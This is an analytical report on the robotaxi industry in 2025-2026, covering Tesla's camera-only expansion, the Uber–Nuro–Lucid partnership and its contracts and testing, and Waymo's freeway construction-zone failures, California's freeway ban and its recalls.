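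The main attraction of using only cameras is scale. Cameras are cheap, and every new Tesla already has them. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, and customers have driven billions of miles with the software. A hazard that occurs once in ten million miles would occur about 100 times in each billion miles, compared with about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that people drive with eyes alone, and that extra sensors create a problem because the software has to choose between conflicting readings.

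Disagreement between sensors can be useful, though. If low sun blinds a camera, a lidar return may be the only sign that something is in the road. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, including sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A car with only one kind of sensor has the least information in these conditions, but the crashes do not prove that cameras are inadequate, because human drivers crash in fog too.

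The billions of customer miles are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, because in nearly all of them a person was ready to intervene. If the software made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drove that far in a year would correct it once and would probably come to trust the car. A fleet of 200 robotaxis, each covering 100 miles a day, would make two such mistakes daily with nobody there to brake. Customer data helps Tesla find and fix these mistakes, but to learn how many remain, it has to study what the software would have done without the human, or run cars with no human in them.

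### Texas and Florida

Tesla opened its first Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee Tesla called a "safety monitor" rode in the front passenger seat, with a switch to stop the car but no steering wheel. In January 2026, Tesla began offering the public some Austin rides without a monitor. It started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In its July update, Tesla described all six cities as "Ramping Unsupervised", which doesn't specify how many of the cars in each still had an employee aboard.

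These were easier places to begin. When Tesla launched in Austin, Texas had nothing like California's sequence of permits, so the company could largely decide for itself when to remove the monitor. The weather also helps. IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026) describes Tesla's target cities as sunbelt and tourist markets where climate, policy and demand all favour quick growth. Success there is evidence that cameras can be enough in good conditions, but it only partly applies to a foggy evening in San Francisco.

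On its July 2026 earnings call, Tesla said that federal regulators supported automated driving while state and city rules varied widely, and that it would win regulators over with the performance of its cars. This seems inconsistent with its record in California, where companies start demonstrating performance by logging test miles. According to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Tesla also expected demand to far exceed supply and considered reliability the key to expansion. If so, permits explain why Tesla had no driverless cars in the Bay Area, but not why its fleets in Texas were small.

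On 3 September Tesla put its Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. NHTSA sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. Tesla asked for more time and got a 30-day extension, to 30 October. Zoox, which also has a purpose-built vehicle, instead sought a federal exemption, and on 30 July won one covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

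Tesla publishes its mileage more readily than its fleet size. By the end of September its cars had driven almost 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver. 苏 reports that this total had grown eightfold since the previous quarter, so Tesla must have driven roughly 1.75 million of those miles between July and September, or 19,000 a day. If a busy robotaxi covers between 100 and 200 miles a day, that would require an average of about 95 to 190 cars over the quarter. The fleet was probably larger by the end of the quarter, since mileage was growing by at least 10% a week. By comparison, Waymo had about 3,000 cars in May.

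### Nevada approves 5,000 cars

On 5 June 2026 Tesla asked the Nevada Transportation Authority for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during its first 12 months there. Tesla had held a state testing permit since September 2025 and had already built a maintenance base in the area.

The authority first responded on 27 July with an interim order allowing ten cars, under conditions listed in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026). Tesla had to keep to the Las Vegas Strip corridor and to roads with speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less, and could not pick anyone up within a quarter of a mile of the main airport. It also had to provide "appropriate human supervision" and report any crash or system failure within five working days. Zoox was already running about 50 cars in the city.

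Popa's article was out of date within a day, because on 20 August the commissioners unanimously approved the full application, along with applications from Waymo and a third company, Aviari Services, for up to 1,000 cars each. The approval also covers the airport, but the county's aviation department has to agree before any company can serve it.

Tesla asked for the limit of 5,000 cars, which would be more than Waymo's entire national fleet. The 12 months begin only when the authority issues the permit. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), staff must first verify that Tesla has met conditions on inspections, insurance, fares and access for disabled passengers. Tesla then has 120 days to start. In July, it still listed Las Vegas as in preparation. Based on the mileage estimate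 above, its driverless fleet in all cities was a small fraction of what Nevada alone would now allow.

California's process differs from Nevada's in its order as much as in its strictness. Nevada granted Tesla a high limit early and attached conditions to its use, whereas California would require Tesla to complete two rounds of testing before it could apply to charge for driverless rides. Tesla still needs approval from Nevada's authority for any change to its operating domain.

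### The crash record

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including many minor ones. For driver-assistance software such as FSD (Supervised), they must report only the more serious crashes. A Tesla with a driver in San José can therefore scrape a parked car without appearing in the federal data, while a driverless Waymo might well appear for the same scrape.

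Tesla's filings show 14 crashes in the Austin service between its launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026. The filings give the date, the speed, the object struck and the worst injury. Tesla withheld the written account of each crash as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell how the crashes happened or who was at fault. Waymo publishes its accounts, and the IIHS study needed them to sort the crashes it examined.

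A crash rate calculated from the 14 crashes and Tesla's mileage would not be comparable to Waymo's. All of those cars had a monitor on board who may have prevented other crashes, while Waymo's statistics include only miles without a human driver. Tesla's chart of paid Robotaxi miles does not break them down by city or by whether they were supervised. Many of the crashes may also have been too minor to count as injury crashes, the measure Waymo uses to compare itself with human drivers.

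Tesla's account of its driverless cars is more favourable. In the spring of 2026, according to IT之家, the company reported no accidents or injuries in its unsupervised service in Texas. This meant little because the mileage was so low. Even by the end of June, the driverless total was only about 250,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance, and could easily have had none, based on the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in its own cities (3.77 injury crashes per million miles).

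By the end of September, Tesla's driverless cars had driven enough miles for a full count of their injury crashes, with locations and descriptions, to begin to show whether their crash rate was closer to that of human drivers or Waymo. Over 2 million miles, the same human rate gives between seven and eight injury crashes, and Waymo's rate gives one or two. The count could not yet show anything useful about deaths, because even Waymo has not driven enough miles for that.

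### Forecasts and outcomes

Reuters describes Tesla's robotaxi plans as central to Musk's case for the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Musk and Tesla have for years given dates for those plans, so Tesla's progress can be checked against those dates.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; first public rides in June 2025 |
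| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | Public rides in Austin without a monitor from January 2026; Bay Area cars still had drivers in late 2026 |
| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two markets, both with employees in the cars |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, by the end of 2025 | First public rides without a monitor came in January 2026; seven areas by July 2026, counting the Bay Area |
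| January 2026 | Seven new metropolitan areas in the first half of 2026 | Dallas and Houston on time; Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July; Las Vegas and Phoenix still in preparation |

Musk attached conditions to some of these forecasts, including regulatory approval for the one in July 2025, but all of them were too optimistic. The errors have become much smaller. The 2019 forecast was off by years, and the actual number of robotaxis was zero, whereas three of the seven cities promised for the first half of 2026 opened only weeks late. It may be reasonable to add some months to Tesla's next forecast for Texas or Florida.

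Tesla's delays have been longer in California. According to Reuters, Tesla said for more than a year that a driverless service there was months away, pending approval from state regulators. During that time it criticised the DMV's draft rules but did not apply for the permit or drive the test miles that an application requires.

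## How Uber, Nuro and Lucid built and tested their robotaxi, July 2025 to October 2026

Uber returned to robotaxis in July 2025, with Nuro responsible for the driving software, Lucid for the car and Uber for the customers. Uber had once tried to develop driving software itself. Tesla, by contrast, builds its own cars, writes their software and runs the app that dispatches them.

### Uber's first attempt

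In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a DMV permit. It argued that it didn't need one because an employee watched the road from the driver's seat. Tesla now takes a similar position on its Bay Area service. The DMV disagreed with Uber and ordered the cars off the road, and they were gone about a week after the launch (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*).

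Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, accusing the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking thousands of confidential files when he left Google's self-driving project. Uber had bought his new company. They settled a year later, and Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million. Levandowski was criminally convicted in 2020 and received a presidential pardon in 2021.

Uber had meanwhile moved its tests to Tempe, Arizona, where one of the Volvos flipped in a collision in March 2017. A year later another Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator, who might still have braked, was watching a television show on her phone.

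Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 to Aurora, which also develops driving software. It has worked through partners since then. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* explains this as a way to stay in the market without paying the full cost of developing the technology. But partners can leave. Waymo offers its cars through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, but Maxwell reports that it will end the arrangement and launch its own app there in January 2028. Uber is less likely to lose a fleet this way if it owns the cars or its contractors own them on its behalf.

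### Nuro gives up building vehicles

Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, two engineers from Google's self-driving car project, founded Nuro in 2016 to deliver goods. Its first vehicle, the R1, held about twelve bags of groceries and was used alongside modified Toyota Priuses in a 2018 supermarket pilot in Scottsdale, Arizona. Its successor, the R2, was 43 inches wide and had no steering wheel, pedals or room for a person. *Nuro*, a technical summary by kvynlim, says the R2 was the first automated vehicle to receive an exemption from NHTSA's safety standards.

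Uber first worked with Nuro in 2022, on food delivery. iTiger's *Uber to Invest $300 Million in EV Maker Lucid* reports that Nuro stopped building its own vehicles the following year to concentrate on software. Nuro began offering its software under licence in September 2024 and raised $106 million in April 2025 to support the change. Its founders, Zhu and Ferguson, then announced the robotaxi programme in *All Roads, All Rides, All Over the World* (2025). A licence suits a small company because the customer pays for the factory and the fleet, but it also means Nuro has to make its software work in a vehicle somebody else designed.

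When the partners announced the programme, Zhu cited five years of driverless deployments in several cities and states. That record is relevant, but it is limited evidence that Nuro can safely carry passengers in an SUV on a 45-mile-an-hour road. Nuro's business in those years was delivery, so its vehicles had no passengers to protect, and the R2 was legally a low-speed vehicle, limited to 25 miles an hour.

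### Who does what

Uber and Lucid signed a production agreement on 16 July 2025 and announced the programme with Nuro the next day. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes the agreement, although Lucid blacked out the prices, many of the deadlines and much of the section on liability. Nuro, which did not sign this agreement, has a separate one with Lucid that the filing describes but does not reproduce.

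| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design, build and certify the car | Lucid |
| Supply and update the driving software | Nuro |
| Prepare the safety case | Nuro, with information from Lucid |
| Obtain permits for automated driving | Uber, Nuro or both |
| Own and operate the cars | Uber or fleet companies it chooses |
| Dispatch the cars | Uber, only through its own app |
| Provide warranty repairs and parts | Lucid, under a separate agreement |

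Lucid installs the sensors and computer on its assembly line in Arizona, and Nuro's software is added when Uber puts the car into service, according to the joint announcement published by Lucid (2025). Uber agreed to buy at least 20,000 cars over six years. However, Lucid may stop making the ordinary Gravity, and the robotaxi version with it, at any time. If Lucid then cannot extend production and Uber has not yet bought its minimum, the rest of the commitment lapses.

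Day-to-day care of the fleet is less settled. Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* reported in April 2026 that Uber and an unnamed third party would operate and maintain the cars. Lucid's standard warranty covers most parts for four years or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first. A robotaxi that drives 100 to 200 miles a day would reach that mileage in about eight to sixteen months. Uber and Lucid evidently saw the problem, because they added special warranty terms for the robotaxi, but Lucid withheld the two pages that contain them.

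### Who answers for a crash

Someone hurt by one of these cars could sue any of the three companies. Their contracts determine which company ultimately pays, but the public text covers this only partly.

Lucid promises to defend Uber against injury and property claims and to cover its losses, with several exceptions. One is for violations of the law, including the permit rules for robotaxis, and Lucid blacked out most of the others. Uber makes a similar promise to Lucid for other claims, whose descriptions Lucid also blacked out. If the evidence does not point to one company alone, the claim becomes a "joint claim", which the two must manage together.

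Nuro's responsibility to Lucid is clearer. Its agreement with Lucid must require it to carry insurance and to compensate Lucid for claims arising from what the driving system does or fails to do. Lucid also doesn't test the software updates that Nuro sends to the cars, and accepts no liability for defects in them. So if a software error causes a crash, Nuro probably has to bear any cost that falls on Lucid. The filing does not give the terms between Nuro and Uber. Those may matter more, because passengers will think of Uber first.

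Some failures will not be clearly attributable to either the software or the car. The agreement calls these "interoperability issues". A fault qualifies if the driving system is not its only cause and engineers cannot reproduce it in a sound car without that system. The companies then look for the cause together and share responsibility for the repair in proportion to fault. If Uber and Lucid cannot resolve a dispute under their contract, it goes to confidential arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never learn which of them was at fault.

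Recalls are awkward for a similar reason. Uber and Lucid's contract lets only Lucid, not Uber, decide whether to recall the cars, so Lucid could have to judge a defect in software that it did not write and does not test. The clause does not bind Nuro, which can file a recall itself. The arrangement should work as long as Nuro reports faults promptly. Waymo, by contrast, both finds software faults and decides on recalls itself.

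### From $300 million to $500 million

Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid when it ordered the cars. Lucid was to spend the money on engineering the robotaxi and on general purposes, and Uber could not sell the shares for 18 months. Lucid (2025) later announced that the investment had closed in early September 2025. Capital Brief reported that the deal would give Uber about 5% of Lucid and make it the second-largest shareholder, after Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

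Uber also invested in Nuro and took a seat on its board. Neither company disclosed the amount in the July announcement, which referred only to planned "multi-hundred-million dollar investments" in both partners. PhocusWire (2026) cites other reports that put the Nuro investment at $500 million. Uber's total investment in Lucid later reached the same amount.

Uber invested another $200 million in Lucid in April 2026, bringing its total to $500 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. On the same day, Uber raised its order to at least 35,000 cars, including a smaller model that Lucid had not yet begun to make. Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that Uber received 24,038,462 shares for its money, or about $8.32 each. Based on the share count in the filing, this was between 6% and 7% of the company. Uber paid less than in 2025 for a larger stake, and the price implied that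 Lucid was worth about $3 billion, half as much as the year before.

An affiliate of the Saudi fund invested $550 million at the same time and raised its credit line to Lucid to about $2.5 billion. Lucid's survival therefore depends much more on the fund than on Uber. But if either partner fails, Uber would lose part of its investment and, at least for a time, its supply of exclusive robotaxis.

### The car

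The robotaxi is a version of the Gravity, a large electric SUV that Lucid also sells to the public. It still has a steering wheel and pedals, which are useful during testing and let Lucid avoid the questions NHTSA asked Tesla about a car without them.

The Gravity senses its surroundings with high-resolution cameras, radar and solid-state lidar. Older lidar units spin to sweep a laser around the car. A solid-state unit steers or flashes its light without a rotating assembly, so it has less to wear out and is usually cheaper, but it covers only part of the scene, so a car needs several. The Gravity's mix of sensors is much closer to a Waymo's than to a Tesla's. Nuro's system also includes microphones that detect sirens and equipment that cleans the sensors, according to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, which described the design before the Lucid deal.

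All the sensor readings go to Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, a computer designed for vehicles. It runs what Nuro describes as an end-to-end AI model, a single network like the one in Tesla's recent software, with safeguards to catch bad decisions. Neither Nuro nor Lucid explained in the announcement how the safeguards work or how often they override the model, so it is unclear how much protection they add.

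A robotaxi needs backup systems that an ordinary car can do without. If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort, but in a robotaxi a second system has to take over at once. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes duplicate sensors for steering angle and force, duplicate brake sensors, and a "fail-operational" braking path, meaning that the car can still stop properly after a component breaks. The electrical supply also has a backup. These are the right things to duplicate, but Lucid published the description to promote the car and gave no failure rates or stopping distances.

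The ordinary Gravity has an official range of up to 450 miles, more than two days' work at the mileages given above. A longer range lets a robotaxi spend less time charging and more time on the road. The robotaxi version will probably fall short of 450 miles, because its computer and sensors draw power all day and the roof equipment adds drag.

Uber designed the cabin. Riders can use screens to adjust the heated seats, temperature and music, contact support, or ask the car to pull over, according to Lucid. Another display shows the route and the objects the software has detected, and exterior lights help riders find the right car.

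### One stop at a crosswalk

A single stop illustrates the division between Nuro's software and Lucid's car. Suppose a Gravity is about to turn right at 15 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk 40 feet ahead.

Nuro's software detects the person, predicts that she will keep walking, and decides to stop before the crosswalk. It then works out how quickly to slow down. The steady deceleration needed is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. At 15 miles an hour the car covers 22 feet a second, so stopping in 40 feet requires 22 × 22 ÷ 80, or about 6 feet per second every second. The car loses roughly 4 miles an hour each second and stops in a little under four seconds. This is gentle braking, since a car can slow down several times faster in an emergency on dry road.

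The software sends that deceleration to the car as a request, and Lucid's control system works out the braking force needed. Specifying a brake pressure instead would be harder to get right, because five passengers and their luggage make the car heavier, so it needs more force to produce the same deceleration. Lucid's system divides the force between the electric motors and the hydraulic brakes. The motors can run as generators, which slows the car and returns energy to the battery. The hydraulic brakes press pads against discs and supply whatever force the motors can't.

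The split changes during the stop because the motors slow the car less effectively as it nears a standstill, and the hydraulic brakes take over. The hydraulic brakes also provide more of the braking when the battery is too full to accept much energy. Riders should not feel these changes. Sensors in the brakes send Nuro's software data on how much braking force is available, and the software can adjust the braking throughout the stop, for example if the pedestrian drops her phone and turns back for it.

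In an image Lucid released, the cabin screen shows the planned turn from above with the words "Waiting for pedestrians". GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) points out that a rider in the back may not be able to see a pedestrian in front of the SUV and has no driver to ask. Without an explanation, the rider could mistake a correct stop for a breakdown.

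This arrangement lets each company work on the part it knows. Nuro can request the same deceleration from another manufacturer's car, and Lucid can improve its brakes without rewriting the driving software. If the Gravity stopped three feet into the crosswalk, investigators could start by comparing the deceleration that Nuro's software requested with the deceleration that Lucid's car delivered. A late request would point to Nuro, and weak braking after a timely request would point to Lucid. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the request was reasonable given the information Nuro's software had, but the car had reported more braking force than it could supply. The agreement's clause on interoperability is presumably meant for this kind of fault.

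### From the first cars to employee rides

A prototype was already driving itself around Nuro's closed track in Las Vegas when the companies announced the programme. The first cars for the test fleet arrived in September 2025. In late October people were still driving them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025), and Uber expected to have more than a hundred within months. Developers normally begin with human drivers because a new vehicle's sensors sit at different heights and angles from those on earlier cars. Engineers have to calibrate the sensors and collect recordings before they can trust the software to steer.

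Nuro began testing automated driving on public roads in December 2025, starting in the Bay Area with a safety operator in each car, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber Unveil Robotaxi at CES* (2026). On 5 January 2026 the partners showed what they called a "production-intent" version at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. The term means that the design is close to the one the factory will build. Reuters' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year* (2026) described the debut as a key step towards commercial service, though the cars on the road were still engineering prototypes.

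Selected Uber employees began taking rides in early April. They ordered a Gravity through the ordinary Uber app, and it drove them around San Francisco with a safety operator at the wheel. The companies wanted to see how the software, the car and the app worked together, and in particular how the car managed pick-ups and drop-offs, which continuous test driving doesn't cover. These are difficult because the rider may be standing at a bus stop or in a driveway, and the car has to find a safe, legal spot nearby, pull in across a cycle lane, wait while someone loads a suitcase, and then rejoin the traffic.

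Employees are convenient first riders, but not typical ones. They know they are in a test, they probably forgive a bad drop-off more readily than a paying customer would, and few are likely to be drunk or travelling with small children. Uber could learn from their rides whether the service basically worked, but not how the public would treat it.

By April the engineering fleet had grown to about 100 cars. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, counts more than 100 by November across the Bay Area and Houston. Kothari also says road tests began in January, but the partners' own announcements support December. Testing went on around the clock, according to Faisal (2026) in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. Night testing matters because darkness affects cameras much more than lidar or radar. Every car still had a safety operator at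 the end of October, although the DMV had cleared Nuro in May to test the Gravity without one.

### Miles and disengagements

Companies that test automated cars in California must tell the DMV each year how far the cars drove and how often they had a "disengagement", meaning that the technology failed or the safety operator took over because of a concern. Nuro's cars drove 157,561 miles and had 244 disengagements, up from 103 in 2024, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which took the figures from the DMV's 2025 data. Waymo logged about 3.3 million test miles in the same period and Zoox about 1.2 million.

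Nuro's figures work out to one disengagement every 646 miles. At that rate, if 100 cars each drove 150 miles a day, operators would have to take over about 23 times a day. Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog said the data "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" in the new robotaxi.

The criticism has a serious flaw because the figures cover a different period. The California DMV's reporting year ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, and the Gravity began driving itself on public roads in December 2025, so the 244 disengagements must have happened almost entirely in Nuro's earlier test cars. They are some evidence about Nuro's software in general, since the Gravity uses a newer version of it, but none about how that software performs in Lucid's car. If the DMV keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the first annual figures that include the Gravity in early 2027.

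The rise from 103 to 244 disengagements is also hard to interpret, because a company that drives further, or moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre, can record more disengagements even if its software is improving. The rise would be worrying if Nuro had driven the same distance on the same kinds of road in both years.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because each company decides what to count, as The Robot Report noted of the 2023 figures. One company might tell its operators to take over whenever they feel uneasy near a school, while another might tell them to wait until a collision looks likely. The first would report far more disengagements but might well have the safer test programme. A public ranking by disengagements also gives companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers.

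The annual disengagement count combines takeovers that prevent a crash with those that only end an awkward wait behind a parked lorry, and it does not record what would have happened without them. It also leaves out mistakes that the operator failed to notice.

Collisions are more concrete, and companies must report those to the DMV as well. But Nuro's cars drove only 157,561 miles, so even a perfect record would prove little. At the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, ordinary drivers would have had about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, and Nuro's cars also had safety operators. A collision in which another driver hit a stationary test car would also count, though it would reveal nothing about the software.

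Nuro could not learn enough about rare dangers from road miles alone, so it also used track tests and large numbers of simulations. Before it removed the operators from its cars on public roads, it ran cars without drivers on its Las Vegas track, testing encounters with pedestrians and with road users who failed to give way. An engineer can repeat a staged near-miss fifty times in an afternoon, changing the speed or the light each time, while a car in Palo Alto might not encounter one for months. But track tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to stage, and simulated pedestrians behave only in ways their model allows.

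## Waymo's freeway failures, California's ban and the recall of 4,488 vehicles, May to November 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 271 million miles without a human driver, over a thousand times the distance Nuro's test cars covered in 2025, but they still could not reliably avoid closed freeway lanes. Between April and November, Waymo changed its software or procedures three times to fix this, but more cars drove into closures after each change.

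### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

The first failures happened in Phoenix. On 11 April a Waymo drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five more times, according to Waymo's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures and better responses to them.

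On 18 May seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, as saying that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit. The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

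All 13 of these events fell on three dates. Because the cars share their software, if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. How many cars enter the closure depends partly on how quickly staff notice the first and reroute the others.

### How a car can mistake a closed lane for an open one

Waymo told NHTSA that in any given event the software failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Its published explanation is one sentence long, and the company left blank the recall form's separate field for the cause of the defect.

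The first explanation concerns perception. Crews usually close a freeway lane with a diagonal row of cones that moves traffic over, then a line of cones along the edge of the closed lane. At freeway speeds, the cones in that second line can be up to about 100 feet apart, while a car is only about 15 feet long. People see a row of cones as a barrier, but software has to detect each cone from far enough away, often at night, and then work out that together they close the lane. The closed lane may also be empty, which in normal traffic is a reason to use it.

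The second explanation concerns planning. Suppose a Waymo is travelling at 60 miles an hour beside a coned-off lane when a lorry on its other side starts to drift towards it. The planner gives each path penalties and picks the path with the lowest total. Braking in the lane scores 40, because the lorry will still come close. Swerving through a gap in the cones scores 30, made up of 10 for the remaining danger from the lorry and 20 for crossing the cones, so the car drives into the construction zone.

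Engineers could raise the penalty for crossing cones from 20 to 200. The swerve would then score 210, and the car would brake. But if the software has registered a few scattered objects and no closure, the penalty never applies and the swerve scores only 10. These scores are invented, since Waymo does not publish its own, but whatever the real scores are, a better ranking of hazards helps only when the car has recognised the closure.

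A car that enters a closed lane without detecting the closure is unlikely to slow down. Waymo says the defect may cause its cars to "drive at speed" through construction zones, where people may be working on foot behind a parked truck.

### The June recall

Waymo's Safety Board, a more senior internal body, took up the issue on 1 June and decided on 8 June to conduct a software recall. The recall, number 26E035, covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation driving system and able to drive on freeways without a human. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 events had led to a collision or an injury.

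In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) dated Waymo's report to 12 June, within the five working days that federal law allows. The version that NHTSA published is dated 17 June and describes the remedy only in general terms, as still to come. Waymo's amended report of 2 July gives more information, including that the company had begun updating cars on 16 June.

The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations, improving how it identified planned closures and giving remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered one.

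Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update, and every affected car had it by 29 June. Public freeway rides began returning at the end of July. The recall report does not describe how Waymo tested the fix. Engineers can replay the Phoenix and Bay Area closures in simulation to confirm that the new software avoids them, but future closures may have cones placed differently, on a curve or in the rain.

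### Eleven more cars in closed lanes

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated its software again, this time to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall document, quoted in Wilkins).

Three days later, on 9 November, three Waymos entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones. These must be the three cars that the DMV reported in an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco's airport. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, dates the Burlingame incident to the previous week.

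Rivers puts the next incident a day after the construction-zone entries, which makes it 10 November. A California Highway Patrol officer was running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights flashing to slow the traffic behind it, so that debris can be cleared or a crew ahead protected. A Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the attempt spread widely online, and places the two November incidents on US 101 and Interstate 280.

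A traffic break is difficult for driving software because it is an exception to rules that hold almost everywhere else. Drivers may normally overtake a slow vehicle when there is room, but in a traffic break they must stay behind the patrol car even though the road ahead of it is empty. The break moves with the patrol car, so it has no cones, and no map or construction schedule can show it in advance. Most of the changes Waymo made in June concerned construction zones and would have done little to help its cars handle a traffic break.

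### The DMV's order and the nationwide pause

*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted two of Waymo's permits, for deployment and driverless testing, on 11 November. The order became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the hazard came from "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision.

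Groveman stressed that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. In May, Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways itself, and the DMV could still wait for a remedy. By November, Waymo had installed that remedy in every affected car, but the cars were entering closures again, which made another promise of better software less credible.

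The order remains in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. KQED's report mentions no deadline, and no mileage or test that would count as proof. The DMV restricted two of Waymo's permits, but not the one for testing with a safety operator. Waymo can therefore apparently still test a fix on California's freeways with a trained person ready to brake, which is probably the quickest way to gather the evidence the DMV wants.

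The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide on 17 November, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). Continuing elsewhere would have been hard to justify, because Waymo's cars used the same software in Phoenix, where the failures had started.

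### Two recalls on 19 November

Waymo filed two software recalls with NHTSA on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Both cover the same 4,488 cars, which appear to be Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes one report that gave a smaller figure for the November recalls, 3,871 vehicles. That is the figure for the June recall, and the report probably repeated it by mistake. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system and left out cars that could not yet drive on freeways without a human. The November recalls include the sixth generation, which Waymo uses in the Ojai.

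**Closed freeway lanes.** Recall 26E086 concerns the eight incidents of October and early November and the three on 9 November. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is close to the wording of the June recall. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. In the meantime it has switched off freeway driving, which avoids the hazard but doesn't improve how the cars handle it. Waymo took a similar interim step in its recall of 3,791 cars that might slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo kept those cars off such roads when flooding was likely.

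**Police hand signals.** The other recall concerns junctions where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

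The hand-signal fault seems to come more from failing to remember a signal than from failing to see it. An officer might hold up a palm to stop a Waymo and then be hidden by a passing bus for two seconds. A person would know that the officer is still there and that the order still applies. Software that relies only on the latest camera images may detect a green light and no officer, and drive on. To avoid this, it has to store the instruction, keep obeying it while the officer is out of sight, and recognise what ends it, such as a wave forward or the officer leaving. If it obeys the instruction for too long, the car blocks the junction after everyone else has gone.

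### Why the earlier fixes were not enough

| Waymo's change | When | Intended effect | Closure entries that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational measures | After 20 April | Better awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May |
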